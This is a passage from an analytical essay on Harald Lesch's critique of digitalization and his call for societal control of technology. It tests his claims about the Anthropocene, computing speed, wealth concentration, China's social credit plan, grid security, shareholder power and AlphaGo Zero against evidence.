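# Harald Lesch's critique of digitalization and his call for societal control of technology

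## The 2016 book: why technology moves faster than ethical judgement

Harald Lesch (born 1960) is a German astrophysicist, philosopher of science and television presenter who criticizes digitalization, the spread of networked microprocessors and data processing into production, administration and private life. He wants society to control technology, with the public and its institutions deciding whether and how to use it, instead of leaving that to whoever can build it or profit from it. He wants the same control over artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, today mostly by learning from data. His argument began in a book about the state of the Earth.

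Lesch has been professor of theoretical astrophysics at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU) since 1995 and has taught philosophy of science at the Munich University of Philosophy since 2002. He studied physics and philosophy at Giessen and Bonn, according to Eimer's (2021) profile in the university magazine *DUZ*. Most Germans know him from the public broadcaster ZDF, where he presents the science programme *Leschs Kosmos*. He joined ZDF in 2008, according to Münchner Kammerspiele's *Harald Lesch*. In April 2026 Munich made him an honorary citizen for his science, public teaching and work on climate protection, as LMU reported in *Harald Lesch named an Honorary Citizen of the City of Munich* (2026).

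Lesch co-wrote two books with Klaus Kamphausen, the first published in 2016. Its title means "Humanity is abolishing itself", which Eimer reads as a deliberate echo of *Deutschland schafft sich ab*, Thilo Sarrazin's 2010 bestseller about Germany's supposed decline. The book is more than 500 pages long and covers subjects from the origin of the universe to what readers can do. Lesch speaks in the first person in the opening chapter.

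### The age of human traces

*Die Menschheit schafft sich ab*, by Lesch and Kamphausen, opens with a joke in which geologists of the distant future dig up central Europe. Among asphalt roads and concrete halls, they find plastic bags bearing the names LIDL, IKEA and ALDI. They take these for the names of four-letter gods and the halls for temples to consumption and growth. Their other finds are serious: synthetic materials that never decayed, large amounts of radioactive material, nearly empty deposits of raw materials, an atmosphere with far more carbon dioxide and methane, and a steep loss of species.

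The Anthropocene is a proposed name for the age that leaves such traces. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen popularized the word in 2000. The teaching slides *Das Anthropozän* (2024) reproduce his account of a conference where the chairman kept calling the present the Holocene, the geological name for the nearly 12,000 years since the last ice age. Crutzen lost his temper and interrupted to say that we were already in the Anthropocene.

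There is even a formula, though *Das Anthropozän als boundary object*, a scholarly introduction to the term, treats it as more emblem than calculation. For most of the Earth's history the rate of change of the Earth system, dE/dt, depended on astronomical forces (A), geophysical forces (G) and the system's internal dynamics (I):

dE/dt = f(A, G, I)

Then humanity (H) joined as a force large enough to matter. Lesch goes further in *Anthropozän für Fussgänger* ("Anthropocene for pedestrians"), lecture slides from 2023 or later, where he writes that human interventions each year exceed those of all other natural forces combined. This is wrong about energy, since sunlight delivers several thousand times the power that people use, but it is defensible for some rates of change, such as the present rise in carbon dioxide.

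### Imagination, science and greed

Lesch explains how one species got this far by starting with birth, when we enter a world that already exists and resists us. A small child rages when things do not go its way, and adults keep changing whatever does not suit them. They can do so on a large scale because they can simulate a future, picturing a goal, how things will stand after reaching it, and what further goals might then open up. Lesch insists that people have never acted senselessly in this. They had good reasons at each stage, and the damage he describes is the combined result of sensible acts.

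Empirical science multiplies people's power to carry out such plans. Lesch and Kamphausen write that every scientific model and hypothesis must be able to fail when tested against reality, and that a hypothesis passes if it predicts correctly. People who know what causes an effect can predict it and then bring it about. Technology is the search for practical uses of the causes that scientists discover. Lesch sees an exponential rise in technical novelty over the past 400 years, though he offers no measure of it.

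From this he concludes that technology is never neutral as to purpose ("niemals zweckneutral") and always aims at something. This is a reply to engineers who say they only supply means, since whoever built the device had an end in mind. It does not show that the end was bad or that users will keep to it. The claim is harder to apply to computers, because their makers designed them to run any program, and their purposes come later from the software and the people who pay for it. Lesch's point still holds, but it applies more to how computers are used than to the hardware.

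Lesch sees greed behind the purposes, and he compares its strength with that of the drive to survive or to reproduce. He borrows the idea of a "mammal imperative" from behavioural research: a mammal constantly checks its rank in the group and tries to improve it. An ant is born a worker, a queen or a male and cannot rise, so ants would never have produced an Anthropocene. If people want possessions for the sake of rank, no amount is ever enough, because rank depends on what others have. His examples go back to the Romans, who stripped Sicily and Spain of trees to build ships, and before them the Etruscans, who felled forests in northern Italy for charcoal to make bronze.

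This is the weakest step in the argument. All people are mammals, so being a mammal cannot explain why Western culture has, as Lesch also holds, changed the Earth more than any other. Science, trade and institutions have to explain that difference, and people can change institutions more easily than instincts.

Lesch thinks people can do better than their instincts. He borrows a distinction from German philosophy between *Verstand* (understanding), which is an instrument, and *Vernunft* (reason), which people use to decide, with wisdom and morality, what to do with that instrument. Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe against all appearances, and Lesch reads this as an appeal to reason over the senses. He says this appeal seems to have died away.

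### Prometheus and the rail trolley

Lesch and Kamphausen illustrate the gap between inventing and judging with two brothers from Greek myth. Prometheus, whose name the Greeks took to mean "forethought", stands for thinking ahead. Epimetheus, "afterthought", looks back, tries to learn from mistakes and begs his brother to be careful. Lesch treats Epimetheus more kindly than Plato does in the *Protagoras*, where Epimetheus foolishly gives all the natural gifts to the animals and has none left for humans, so Prometheus must steal fire for them.

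In the 2016 book, Lesch argues that technology moves faster than ethical judgement. Once harm appears, people have to sort and classify the mistakes and work out which was the worst, while Prometheus, who stands for technical progress, has already hurried on. Lesch compares asking the ethical question "What should I do?" to riding a hand-pumped rail trolley at a comfortable speed. On the next track, technical progress races past like the new Japanese magnetic train, at more than 600 kilometres an hour. If people find out afterwards that the development was a mistake, they have a problem. A year later, in *Digitalisierung*, Lesch grounded the idea in the physical speed of microprocessors, which work too fast for anyone to picture what they do.

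Speed is only part of the problem, though the comparison treats it as the whole. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Faster ethical judgement would not solve this, because there is too little evidence to judge by in the early years.

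In some fields, judgement comes before release. A drug company, for example, may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has judged the results of its trials. Lesch's picture of the train and the trolley fits fields where the law lets builders go ahead and leaves the judging for later, as it does for most software. Legislatures created this arrangement, even if only by not acting, and they can change it.

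### Data and AI in a book about the Earth

Digital technology comes late in the book and takes up little of it. Chapter 21 is titled "From the standard container to digitalized globalization". In the chapter on energy and raw materials, one page is headed "Datenkrake und Stromfresser", roughly "data octopus and power guzzler". *Datenkrake* is a common German nickname for a company that gathers data on everyone. Chapter 32 is about the "acceleration society", and thirteen pages on AI and big data follow it. After these come a chapter called "Be outraged!", an "ethics of the Anthropocene" with a "future contract for humanity", a chapter on freedom and responsibility, and a call for a new Enlightenment.

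The opening chapter explains why digital technology belongs alongside overfishing and dying forests. Networks and algorithms are further examples of tools that people build for good reasons and spread before judging the results. They also need mines and power stations, as other industries do.

In his lecture slides, Lesch expands on his ethics by quoting a rule from the philosopher Hans Jonas: act so that the effects of your action do not destroy future possibilities of genuine human life on Earth. Jonas is asking people to use their foresight to be cautious. For a method, Lesch turns to Karl Popper, who favoured small steps over grand designs. After each step, people should discuss whether the path and the direction are still right. Lesch concedes that this approach is less inspiring than a great plan. He still wants a clear direction, towards a society whose members cooperate and seek balance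 and sustainability.

Popper's method partly answers the trolley problem, because short steps leave time to review their effects. It can also be used to judge how companies introduce technology. A company that releases a new system to hundreds of millions of people at once has taken a very long step, however small the technical change.

Lesch also warns that institutions cannot anticipate the consequences of what they do. They store experience and steer collective behaviour, but they do not think, so they depend on individuals for foresight. If he is right, a new supervisory office would be useful only to the extent that its staff have the relevant knowledge and are free to use it.

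### Whether the argument needs an epoch

Lesch and Kamphausen date the Anthropocene from the birth of Western culture around the Mediterranean, well before Columbus or the steam engine. Geologists who wanted a formal epoch chose the middle of the twentieth century instead. In July 2023 they proposed the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario as the reference point, with plutonium from nuclear tests as the main marker. The responsible body, the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four in March 2024, and the International Union of Geological Sciences let the result stand. Schmetterling Verlag's *Eine kurze Geschichte des Anthropozäns* overstates the 2023 proposal by describing it as the proclamation of a new age.

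The vote does little to weaken Lesch's argument. The committee was deciding whether the geological time scale should have a new unit with a fixed lower boundary, and members could vote against it without denying that humans have added plastic and carbon dioxide to the environment. Several opponents objected precisely because human influence began long before 1950.

The start date matters more than the label because it affects what can be done about the problem. If the trouble began with Western culture, its cause is a habit of mind more than two thousand years old, and a parliament can do little about it. A start around 1950 points to cheap oil, mass consumption and the policies that encouraged both. Lesch's own slides support the later date. According to one caption, based on data from Syvitski and colleagues, people used one and a half times as much energy in the 70 years of the Anthropocene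 as in the whole of the Holocene before it. Roman shipbuilding did lasting damage, but it did not outpace ethical judgement at that rate. The geologists' date therefore suits an argument about speed better, and Lesch could adopt it without giving up anything his argument needs.

### Who "humanity" is

The formula for the Anthropocene uses a single letter, H, for everybody. The political theorist Lorina Buhr finds that the wider debate also treats humanity as a single unit. She writes in *Gesellschaft, Natur, Erde*, drawing on Peter Sloterdijk, that the term "Anthropocene" assigns responsibility to "the human being" in the singular. The title of the 2016 book and the "we" of its opening chapter do the same, grouping a subsistence farmer with the owner of an oil company.

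Lesch's picture of the two tracks has the same gap, because it doesn't show who is driving the train. The remedy depends on who sets the speed. If humanity as a whole does, the remedy is an appeal to everyone's conscience, but if a few firms and their investors do, it is a law that binds them.

Lesch has since moved towards the second view. In 2016 the publisher already blamed "virtual capital" along with the hunger for energy in its description of the book, which BookBeat's *Die Menschheit schafft sich ab* reprints. In his later slides Lesch uses the word *Kapitalozän*, the age of capital, and calls capitalism the essential driving force. He argues that credit lets borrowers spend now what they must earn later, that the need for a return then speeds everything up, and that this acceleration widens inequality. This explains the fast train better than the mammal imperative does, because debt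 gives firms a reason to hurry that apes don't have. It does not explain everything, since the Soviet Union drained the Aral Sea without any shareholders to satisfy.

He still appeals to individuals. The same slides compare Germany's ten tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year with a long-term budget of two, and recommend green electricity, efficient appliances and fewer flights. Those figures already divide "humanity" into people who exceed the budget and people who do not.

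### The power guzzler

When the book came out, its heading about electricity claimed more than the evidence supported. Eric Masanet and colleagues later calculated in *Science* (2020) that the world's data centres did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only about 6 per cent more electricity. More efficient machines had offset nearly all the growth in demand.

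That has changed. The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Their consumption had grown by about 12 per cent a year since 2017, and the agency expected it to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, mainly because of AI. By then Lesch had sharpened his claim. He told Eimer that without a sustainability strategy, digitalization would become a *Brandbeschleuniger* (fire accelerant) for climate change, and credited the sentence to the German government's scientific advisers on the environment.

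The growth in electricity use supports his argument more than the total does. Data centres account for only about a tenth of the rise in electricity demand that the agency expected up to 2030, less than industrial motors or air conditioning. Software may also save power elsewhere. Participants at a Munich meeting in November 2024 asked whether AI could achieve such savings without a rebound effect, in which people use a service more because it has become cheaper and so cancel the saving (Katholische Akademie in Bayern, 2025).

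Global averages also don't show how unevenly the load is distributed. In Ireland, data centres used more than a fifth of all metered electricity in 2024. The Irish energy regulator had told grid operators in 2021 to assess each new data centre's application against the capacity of the local grid, and new connections around Dublin almost stopped.

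## The 2017 essay against total digitalization

In 2017, a year after the first book with Kamphausen, Lesch wrote an essay about digital technology alone, "Digitalisierung – endlich machen wir uns selbst überflüssig" ("Digitalization: at last we are making ourselves superfluous"). The Hanns Seidel Foundation (Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung), which is close to Bavaria's conservative CSU party, published it in 2018 in a volume on digital participation in rural areas. Most of the volume comes from a colloquium on 25 July 2017, according to Franke's introduction (*Einführung*). Lesch must have finished his text at least about a month later, because he mentions the Chancellor's visit to Gamescom, the computer games fair in Cologne, which Angela Merkel opened on 22 August.

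### The slogan

Before Germany's 2017 federal election, the FDP, a pro-business liberal party, was trying to return to parliament after four years out. Lesch quotes its leader, Christian Lindner, as advertising with "Digitalisierung first, Bedenken second" (digitalization first, misgivings second). *Angst und Mut im Wahlkampf der FDP* (Kuck, 2018) gives the wording on the posters as "Digital first. Bedenken second." Lesch thought the slogan sounded like Trump and hoped it was satire. He objects that people can picture the result of an act before they perform it, so introducing a technology everywhere and only then considering the consequences is almost an insult to our intelligence. The slogan offered as policy what he had complained about in 2016, when he said that ethics trundles along on a rail trolley while technology races past.

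The party's programme went further than its slogan. In a July flyer, the FDP (2017) promised clear rules for big data, said that nobody should be able to use people's data against their will, and opposed the blanket storage of communications data by the state. The FDP's *Deutschland muss Digitalweltmeister werden* (2017) lists security as one of the six pillars of Lindner's plan for digitalization. Even the posters carried long explanations in small print, though journalists quoted in the party's *Inhaltlich erneuert, optisch markant* (2017) doubted that passers-by could read them. Lesch was therefore fair to the slogan but not to the party. He still had a point about the order, because the flyer calls for fibre networks, free public Wi-Fi, a digital ministry and 1,000 euros per pupil for school technology without first requiring a study of their effects.

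### Signals too fast to picture

Lesch begins with the speed of computing. Electrical signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, and a modern processor handles up to several billion of them a second, so each step takes about a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). People can watch a washing machine turn at 1,000 revolutions a minute, but they cannot picture a nanosecond. Lesch calls the result an "ethical abyss". He argues that we do not know what we are doing when we do something digitally, so we have nothing on which to base ethical rules.

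Lesch goes too far when he writes that we have not the slightest idea how chips process signals. Engineers specify a processor's logic gate by gate and simulate it before manufacture. After a faulty Pentium chip cost Intel 475 million dollars in 1994, they also began using mathematical proofs to verify more of the arithmetic. Most users cannot follow this, just as most patients cannot follow how an antibiotic works. Such speeds also predate the microprocessor. An FM radio signal oscillates about a hundred million times a second, and legislators regulate broadcasting without needing to picture oscillations that fast.

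Speed matters when machines react to one another before a person can step in. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push the Dow Jones share index down by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, before prices recovered. American regulators responded with automatic five-minute pauses in trading for any share whose price moves too far too quickly. They could do this without following each order, by deciding how far a price may fall before people get time to think.

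Lesch's claim fits trained neural networks, the basis of most current AI, better than it fits chips. Engineers write the procedure that trains a network, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A researcher can read all of those numbers and still be unable to explain a particular answer. The calculation would be just as hard to interpret if someone did it slowly on paper, so the difficulty does not come from nanosecond speeds. People can still judge such a system by testing it, as doctors did with aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, but tests cover only the cases the testers thought of.

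### Machine minders and eight billionaires

If time is money, Lesch continues, faster signals bring in more revenue at lower cost, and machines take over people's work. People stay on as supervisors who watch a few indicators on screens. Even that job shrinks, because other machines are better at checking fast machines. He compares the supervisor to a doctor who judges a patient by temperature, blood count and ECG without seeing what goes on inside. The comparison weakens his point about speed, because doctors make responsible decisions on such readings every day, relying on research into what the readings mean.

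About 46 million people had jobs in Germany in 2024, nearly two million more than in 2017, so workers there did not become superfluous in the years after the essay. But automation can hurt workers without putting them out of work. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that automation explained between 50 and 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure from 1980 to 2016, with losses among groups of workers who had specialized in routine tasks.

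Lesch sees digitalization in its purest form on the stock exchanges. He writes that investors used to hold a share for years and now mostly hold it for a few thousandths of a second. This is true of high-speed traders, who account for about half of American share trading, but investors still hold the average share for months. Lesch argues that computers have made it quicker to earn money from money than from ordinary work, and that this has concentrated capital in fewer and fewer hands for about two decades.

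His evidence for the concentration comes from the development charity Oxfam, which reported in January 2017 that eight men owned as much as the poorest 3.6 billion people. Oxfam compares the largest fortunes on the Forbes list of billionaires with the bank Credit Suisse's estimate of what the poorest half owns. Wealth here means assets minus debts, regardless of income, so a student with large loans and excellent prospects counts as poor, according to the BBC's *Eight billionaires 'as rich as world's poorest half'* (2017).

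Lesch quoted Oxfam's claim that eight men own as much as the poorest half of the world's population, a number Oxfam corrected within months. The poorest half owns so little that a modest correction to the estimate of its wealth changes this number greatly. According to Oxfam's *8 men now own the same as the poorest half*, the number was 85 in January 2014, and it fell to eight after new data lowered the estimate for the poor. Credit Suisse then revised its data again, and the new figure was 42, according to the World Economic Forum's *82% of new wealth last year went to the richest 1%* (2018). JOE reported that the same data raised the previous year's figure from eight to 61.

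Even so, wealth is extremely concentrated. In 2026 Oxfam put the number at 12, according to Daily Sabah's *Billionaires' wealth jumped over 80% since 2020, Oxfam says*. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) reported that the World Inequality Lab, using its own database, found that just under 60,000 people own three times as much as the bottom half of humanity.

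Lesch calls digitalization the technical precondition for this, a weaker claim than calling it the cause. Four of Oxfam's eight men (Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison) made their fortunes from software and online services, and a fifth, Michael Bloomberg, from terminals that deliver financial data. None of them got rich from high-speed trading. The research firm Tabb Group expected high-speed traders to take in less than a billion dollars from American shares in 2017, while the eight men together owned more than 400 billion. Digital technology probably helped concentrate wealth, but mainly because a program costs almost nothing to copy and users go where other users already are.

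Computerization also cannot explain why income inequality grew much more in some rich countries than in others. In 1980, the top 1 per cent received about a tenth of all income in both the United States and Western Europe. By 2016, their share was 20 per cent in the United States and 12 per cent in Western Europe, according to the *World Inequality Report 2018*. Both had the same computers, but their taxes, schools and minimum wages differed.

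### Japan and South Korea as a preview

Lesch uses Japan and South Korea as examples of a digital society. He writes that Japanese families no longer talk, that commuters looking at their phones collide on platforms and fall onto the tracks in their thousands, and that married couples notoriously have little sex. South Koreans, he says, spend four and a half hours a day on their smartphones, and a quarter of teenagers are at risk of addiction. Their government now publishes important information as comics, which he takes as a sign of "creeping re-illiteracy". His footnote cites a single source for this, a report by Christoph Neidhart in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* of 28 February 2015.

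Some of these observations are correct, but the cause is doubtful. Japan's transport ministry counted about 3,000 people a year falling from platforms, but most of them were drunk. The Japan Family Planning Association found that the share of married couples who had gone at least a month without sex rose from 32 per cent in 2004 to 47 per cent in 2016. The rise began before the iPhone reached Japan in 2008. Cyrus Ghaznavi and colleagues found in 2019 that, among young Japanese men, those with low incomes or no regular job were the most likely never to have had sex.

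South Korean 15-year-olds scored 517 points for reading in the 2015 PISA tests, well above the average of 493 for the OECD, the group of mostly rich countries that runs the tests. That score does not suggest illiteracy, but it was down from 556 in 2006. Lesch could have cited this decline, though it would not prove that phones were the cause. In British and American surveys, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in well-being between adolescents.

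The volume that carried Lesch's essay also contains evidence against him. Franke reports in it that researchers who studied German neighbourhood websites found that people used them mainly to get to know one another and to share things, and that the sites mattered most to less mobile groups such as the elderly. Whether a network isolates people seems to depend on what it is for.

South Korea also tried the kind of control that Lesch favours. From 2011, a law barred children under 16 from playing online games between midnight and 6 a.m. It covered computers but mostly left out phones, and young players then moved to phones. The government abolished the law at the start of 2022.

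### China's social credit plan

Lesch's darkest example is China's "social credit system", which he describes using a Deutschlandfunk radio report of 26 May 2017. The government meant to complete the system by 2020, with more than 50 public bodies supplying data on family status, traffic offences, taxes and loans. Every citizen would have a points account and a grade from A to D. People with an A would get preferential treatment from schools and insurers, while those with a D would lose benefits, credit and any chance of a leading position. Citizens would lose points for criticizing the Party on social media.

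China has no national score for citizens, as Vincent Brussee of the Berlin research institute MERICS explained in *China's social credit score – untangling myth from reality* (2022). Grades like those Lesch describes came from local trials, such as the one in the city of Rongcheng, where residents started with 1,000 points. The national system consists mostly of records on companies and of separate blacklists. People on the best-known list, who have ignored court judgments, often over debts, cannot buy air or high-speed rail tickets. By the official count, the authorities refused air tickets 17.5 million times in 2018.

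Lesch was describing a plan, and he was right to worry about what a state could do with combined data. The worst case was the policing of Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, where officers used an app that Human Rights Watch examined in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The system behind the app combined data on people's movements, phones and electricity use to flag individuals for investigation, and the police sent some of them to internment camps. Lesch thought Beijing considered police and informers inadequate for the digital age, but in Xinjiang it kept both and gave them better data.

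### Power stations and routers

On security, Lesch relies on *Wir hacken Deutschland* ("We are hacking Germany"), a documentary by Marcel Kolvenbach that the public broadcaster ARD showed on 22 May 2017. In the film, burglars use a drone to collect data from a house, open its electronic locks and switch off the alarm. The filmmakers argue that attackers could black out Europe in a similar way, because Germany's renewable energy depends on networked meters, wind turbines and solar plants. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security considered such a blackout unlikely. Lesch sides with the film and with Sandro Gaycken, a cyberwarfare researcher who told him that wiring up the whole country was practically absurd.

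The cases he cites were real. An attack on routers cut almost a million Telekom customers off from the internet, and blackmailers encrypted a hospital's data, so the hospital could not take emergency patients. In Ukraine, hackers cut off the power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. Staff restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, which supports Gaycken's preference for analogue equipment.

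Later attacks on wind power did less damage than the film suggested. When hackers disabled a satellite network in February 2022, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 turbines, but they kept generating electricity. According to the Polish security agency CERT Polska, attackers got into more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 and destroyed control equipment, but did not stop production. Arsonists caused more disruption in Berlin in September 2025, when they set fire to two pylons and left about 50,000 customers without electricity.

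Researchers recorded fewer than 10,000 software vulnerabilities a year in the mid-2010s and about 40,000 in 2024. Part of the rise comes from more people looking for flaws. Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws, but they can shut down a hospital with a single one.

Lesch is less careful about costs. He repeats a claim by Jörg Ziercke, then head of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, that cybercrime costs more than the trade in cocaine, heroin and marijuana combined. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that a few unverified survey answers can make up most of such an estimate.

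### Florence's one-way streets

Lesch ends with what he calls personal remarks. He recalls that only doctors in intensive care used to carry pagers, but now we all behave like heart surgeons on call, and many people nearly panic when their phone battery runs low. Russell Clayton and colleagues found a milder reaction in *The Extended iSelf* (2015). When 40 iPhone users heard their phones ring while solving word puzzles but could not answer, their pulse and blood pressure rose and they solved fewer puzzles.

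After his conversation with Gaycken, Lesch also writes that 85 to 90 per cent of human communication takes place without language, so purely digital contact can pass on information but cannot convince anyone. There is no good evidence for that number. Similar figures go back to two experiments that the psychologist Albert Mehrabian published with colleagues in 1967. Participants heard single words such as "maybe" in different tones of voice, and in one experiment also saw photographs of faces, then judged how the speaker felt. Mehrabian combined the results into 7 per cent for words, 38 for tone and 55 for the face, and later stressed that these figures apply only to feelings and attitudes. In a lecture, for example, most of the content is in the words. Digital contact can also include tone and facial expression, since video calls transmit both voice and face.

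His distinction between complicated and complex systems is more useful. Florence's one-way system is complicated, but people who have lived there for a while no longer get lost. It would be complex if the permitted direction depended on how many cars were in the street. For example, traffic might run north while there are fewer than 100 cars and south once there are 100. A driver who counts 99 cars could enter heading north, but would be the hundredth and reverse the direction for everybody. Besides knowing the rule, drivers would have to know what the others are about to do, and the others would be guessing too.

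Navigation apps have had a similar effect. Each driver who follows a recommended shortcut makes it slower, and the app then sends the next driver elsewhere. In January 2018, the small town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 residential streets to through traffic at rush hour because apps kept sending commuters through them.

Lesch objects to who owns the network. Its complexity alone is no cause for alarm, since markets and languages are complex too. Users want to talk and exchange information quickly, but much of the network belongs to "data octopuses" that use whatever they can get. In his Florence, a company would own the street signs and earn money from where the cars went. Lesch blurs an important difference by listing China, Amazon and Facebook together, since a customer can leave Amazon, with some trouble, but a Uyghur in Xinjiang cannot leave the police database.

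### What Lesch asks for

Lesch wants people to weigh the consequences of a digital technology before they introduce it, though he does not call for a ban. He also wants a security system built at the same time as the network.

As the Florence example shows, nobody can fully weigh a system's consequences in advance if users change it by using it. The best substitute is a trial small enough to reverse, which fits the method of small steps that Lesch takes from Popper in his lecture slides. Bavaria was already running such a trial. Franke reports that its "Digital Village" project tested digital services in two model regions before anyone considered extending them to the whole state.

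Lesch admits that security will be expensive and that engineers will have to develop it from scratch. He says experts in the field earn so much that the German army would have to start them on a general's final salary. Germany did put security first with smart meters, one of the devices in the film. A 2016 law required the Federal Office for Information Security to certify the units that connect the meters to the network, and the compulsory rollout could not begin until three manufacturers had passed, which took until early 2020. At the end of 2024 only about 2 per cent of German connections had a smart meter, while Sweden and Italy had fitted them to nearly all of theirs years earlier. Caution was one of several reasons for the delay, and Lesch does not discuss the drawbacks of waiting.

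He also leaves open who should do the weighing. He says he will end by pointing to state institutions, but he ends with the data octopuses instead and names no authority, law or procedure. The politician Markus Blume, writing in the same Hanns-Seidel-Stiftung volume, is hardly more specific. He calls the idea of banning digitalization absurd and wants to shape it instead. Co-editor Holger Magel comes closer to an answer in his closing chapter. He reports a political debate about no longer leaving digitalization to the free market alone, and he wants organized citizens to help shape it once they have acquired the necessary digital skills.

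## The 2018 book: corporate power, artificial intelligence and democratic control

In 2017 Lesch did not say who should weigh the consequences of a new technology. He returned to political questions in his second book with Kamphausen, *Wenn nicht jetzt, wann dann?* ("If not now, when?"), published in 2018 and in paperback in 2019. They felt they owed readers of their first book an answer to the question "What should we do?"

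Most of their answer concerns climate, energy, food and transport. Big data and AI are only two pieces of what they call a ten-thousand-piece jigsaw puzzle. The publisher advertises contributions from the economists Ottmar Edenhofer and Karen Pittel and the environmental researcher Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker, none of whom works mainly on computing.

Lesch and Kamphausen argue that *Durchökonomisierung*, making every area of life earn money, increasingly deprives people of their democratic freedoms. They mention care of the old and the sick, childcare and common property. They complain that the finance minister has become the strongest minister, which they compare to a club treasurer deciding where the club goes on its trip. They list the "digital control society", in which data collected about people are used to steer them, alongside neoliberalism and climate change.

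In the preface they assert this loss of freedom without explaining how it happens. A private nursing home takes away nobody's vote, but when a city sells its waterworks, voters may no longer be able to vote anyone out over the price of water. Berlin sold almost half of its waterworks in 1999 under secret contracts. In 2011 its citizens used a referendum to force the city to publish the contracts, and by the end of 2013 the city had bought the shares back. The same problem is harder to solve with digital networks, because most of them never belonged to a city that could buy them back.

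### The shareholder as ruler

The book's main evidence for the power of money comes from René Proglio, head of the American investment bank Morgan Stanley in France. In a *Daily Telegraph* article of 10 February 2017, he doubted that Paris could win jobs from the City of London after Brexit. He said that firing somebody took three days in London, three months in Switzerland and three years in Paris. He advised against getting carried away with a "humanistic philosophy", since the only objective was to defend shareholders' interests.

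Lesch and Kamphausen take him at his word. They argue that if shareholders' returns are the final reason for everything, anyone who wants to improve the world must first ask shareholders for permission to discuss it, and the shareholders will refuse. They see something theological in this, call the shareholder the real ruler of the planet, and conclude that politics must stop shareholders and the bankers who act for them.

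One banker's remark about where banks should put their staff is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The remark also contains a counterexample, since French law had made dismissal slow regardless of what shareholders wanted. Investors could still take the jobs elsewhere, and governments respond to that threat. In September 2017 President Macron's government capped the damages that courts could award for unfair dismissal. By 2022 the consultancy EY counted about 2,800 finance jobs moving from London to Paris, more than to any other city. Proglio's forecast was wrong, but by then France had moved some way towards what employers wanted.

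The book replies to him by printing all thirty articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. It relies on Article 1, which states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, and insists that this also applies to workers at the far end of a supply chain. It suggests that television should report progress on human rights every evening instead of share prices.

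Article 1 does not settle who may overrule an owner, and Article 17 protects property, which is the basis of the shareholder's claim. Other articles printed in the book would support its argument better. Article 21 gives everyone a part in governing their country, and Article 29 allows the law to limit rights for the general welfare in a democratic society. Together these give a parliament grounds to bind a company. Article 12 protects private life and correspondence, so it applies directly to firms that collect data, but the chapter does not make that connection. The Declaration is not a binding treaty, so these articles need national laws or later treaties to take effect.

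### Founders in place of shareholders

Ordinary shareholders did not control the largest digital companies even when the book appeared in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg had about 60 per cent of the votes at Facebook with less than a fifth of the shares, and Google's two founders had just over half of the votes at its parent company.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, gave its public shareholders almost no control when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its filing created five classes of common stock but offered only one for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), a trust elects and removes most of the directors, and the seven founders hold special shares that give them 50.1 per cent of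 shareholder votes whenever a majority of them agree. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors put AI safety ahead of profit without investors suing them for it.

Proglio and Lesch both describe shareholders who want a return, though Lesch's want it quickly. Investors in Anthropic bought shares in a company that would probably spend its first years on the market burning through billions of dollars and asking for patience, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). They still have some influence, because a company that loses money has to keep raising it, and a falling share price makes that more expensive.

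The book is therefore wrong about who holds power, at least in this industry, but its complaint about democracy still holds. Voters choose neither the founders nor the trustees. There were four trustees in October 2026, and they were to fill a fifth seat themselves. Employees have a small say, since they vote on the trust's choice or dismissal of one particular director if the board's nominating committee objects.

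### What AlphaGo Zero learned

Lesch and Kamphausen introduce AI with the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Lesch and Kamphausen report that it was better than AlphaGo after 36 hours and beat it in all 100 games after 72.

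All three numbers match DeepMind's 2017 paper in *Nature*, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, by David Silver and colleagues. The book is slightly wrong about the older program, which had learned from records of human games and from playing itself, not by training with experts. It also leaves out a harder test, in which a larger AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days beat a stronger version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

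The program contains a neural network that looks at a position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of who will win (v). Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to look ahead and arrives at a better set of move probabilities (π). When the game is over, its result (z) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers (θ) to make this quantity as small as possible:

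(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the internal numbers small. The program played 4.9 million games this way in three days.

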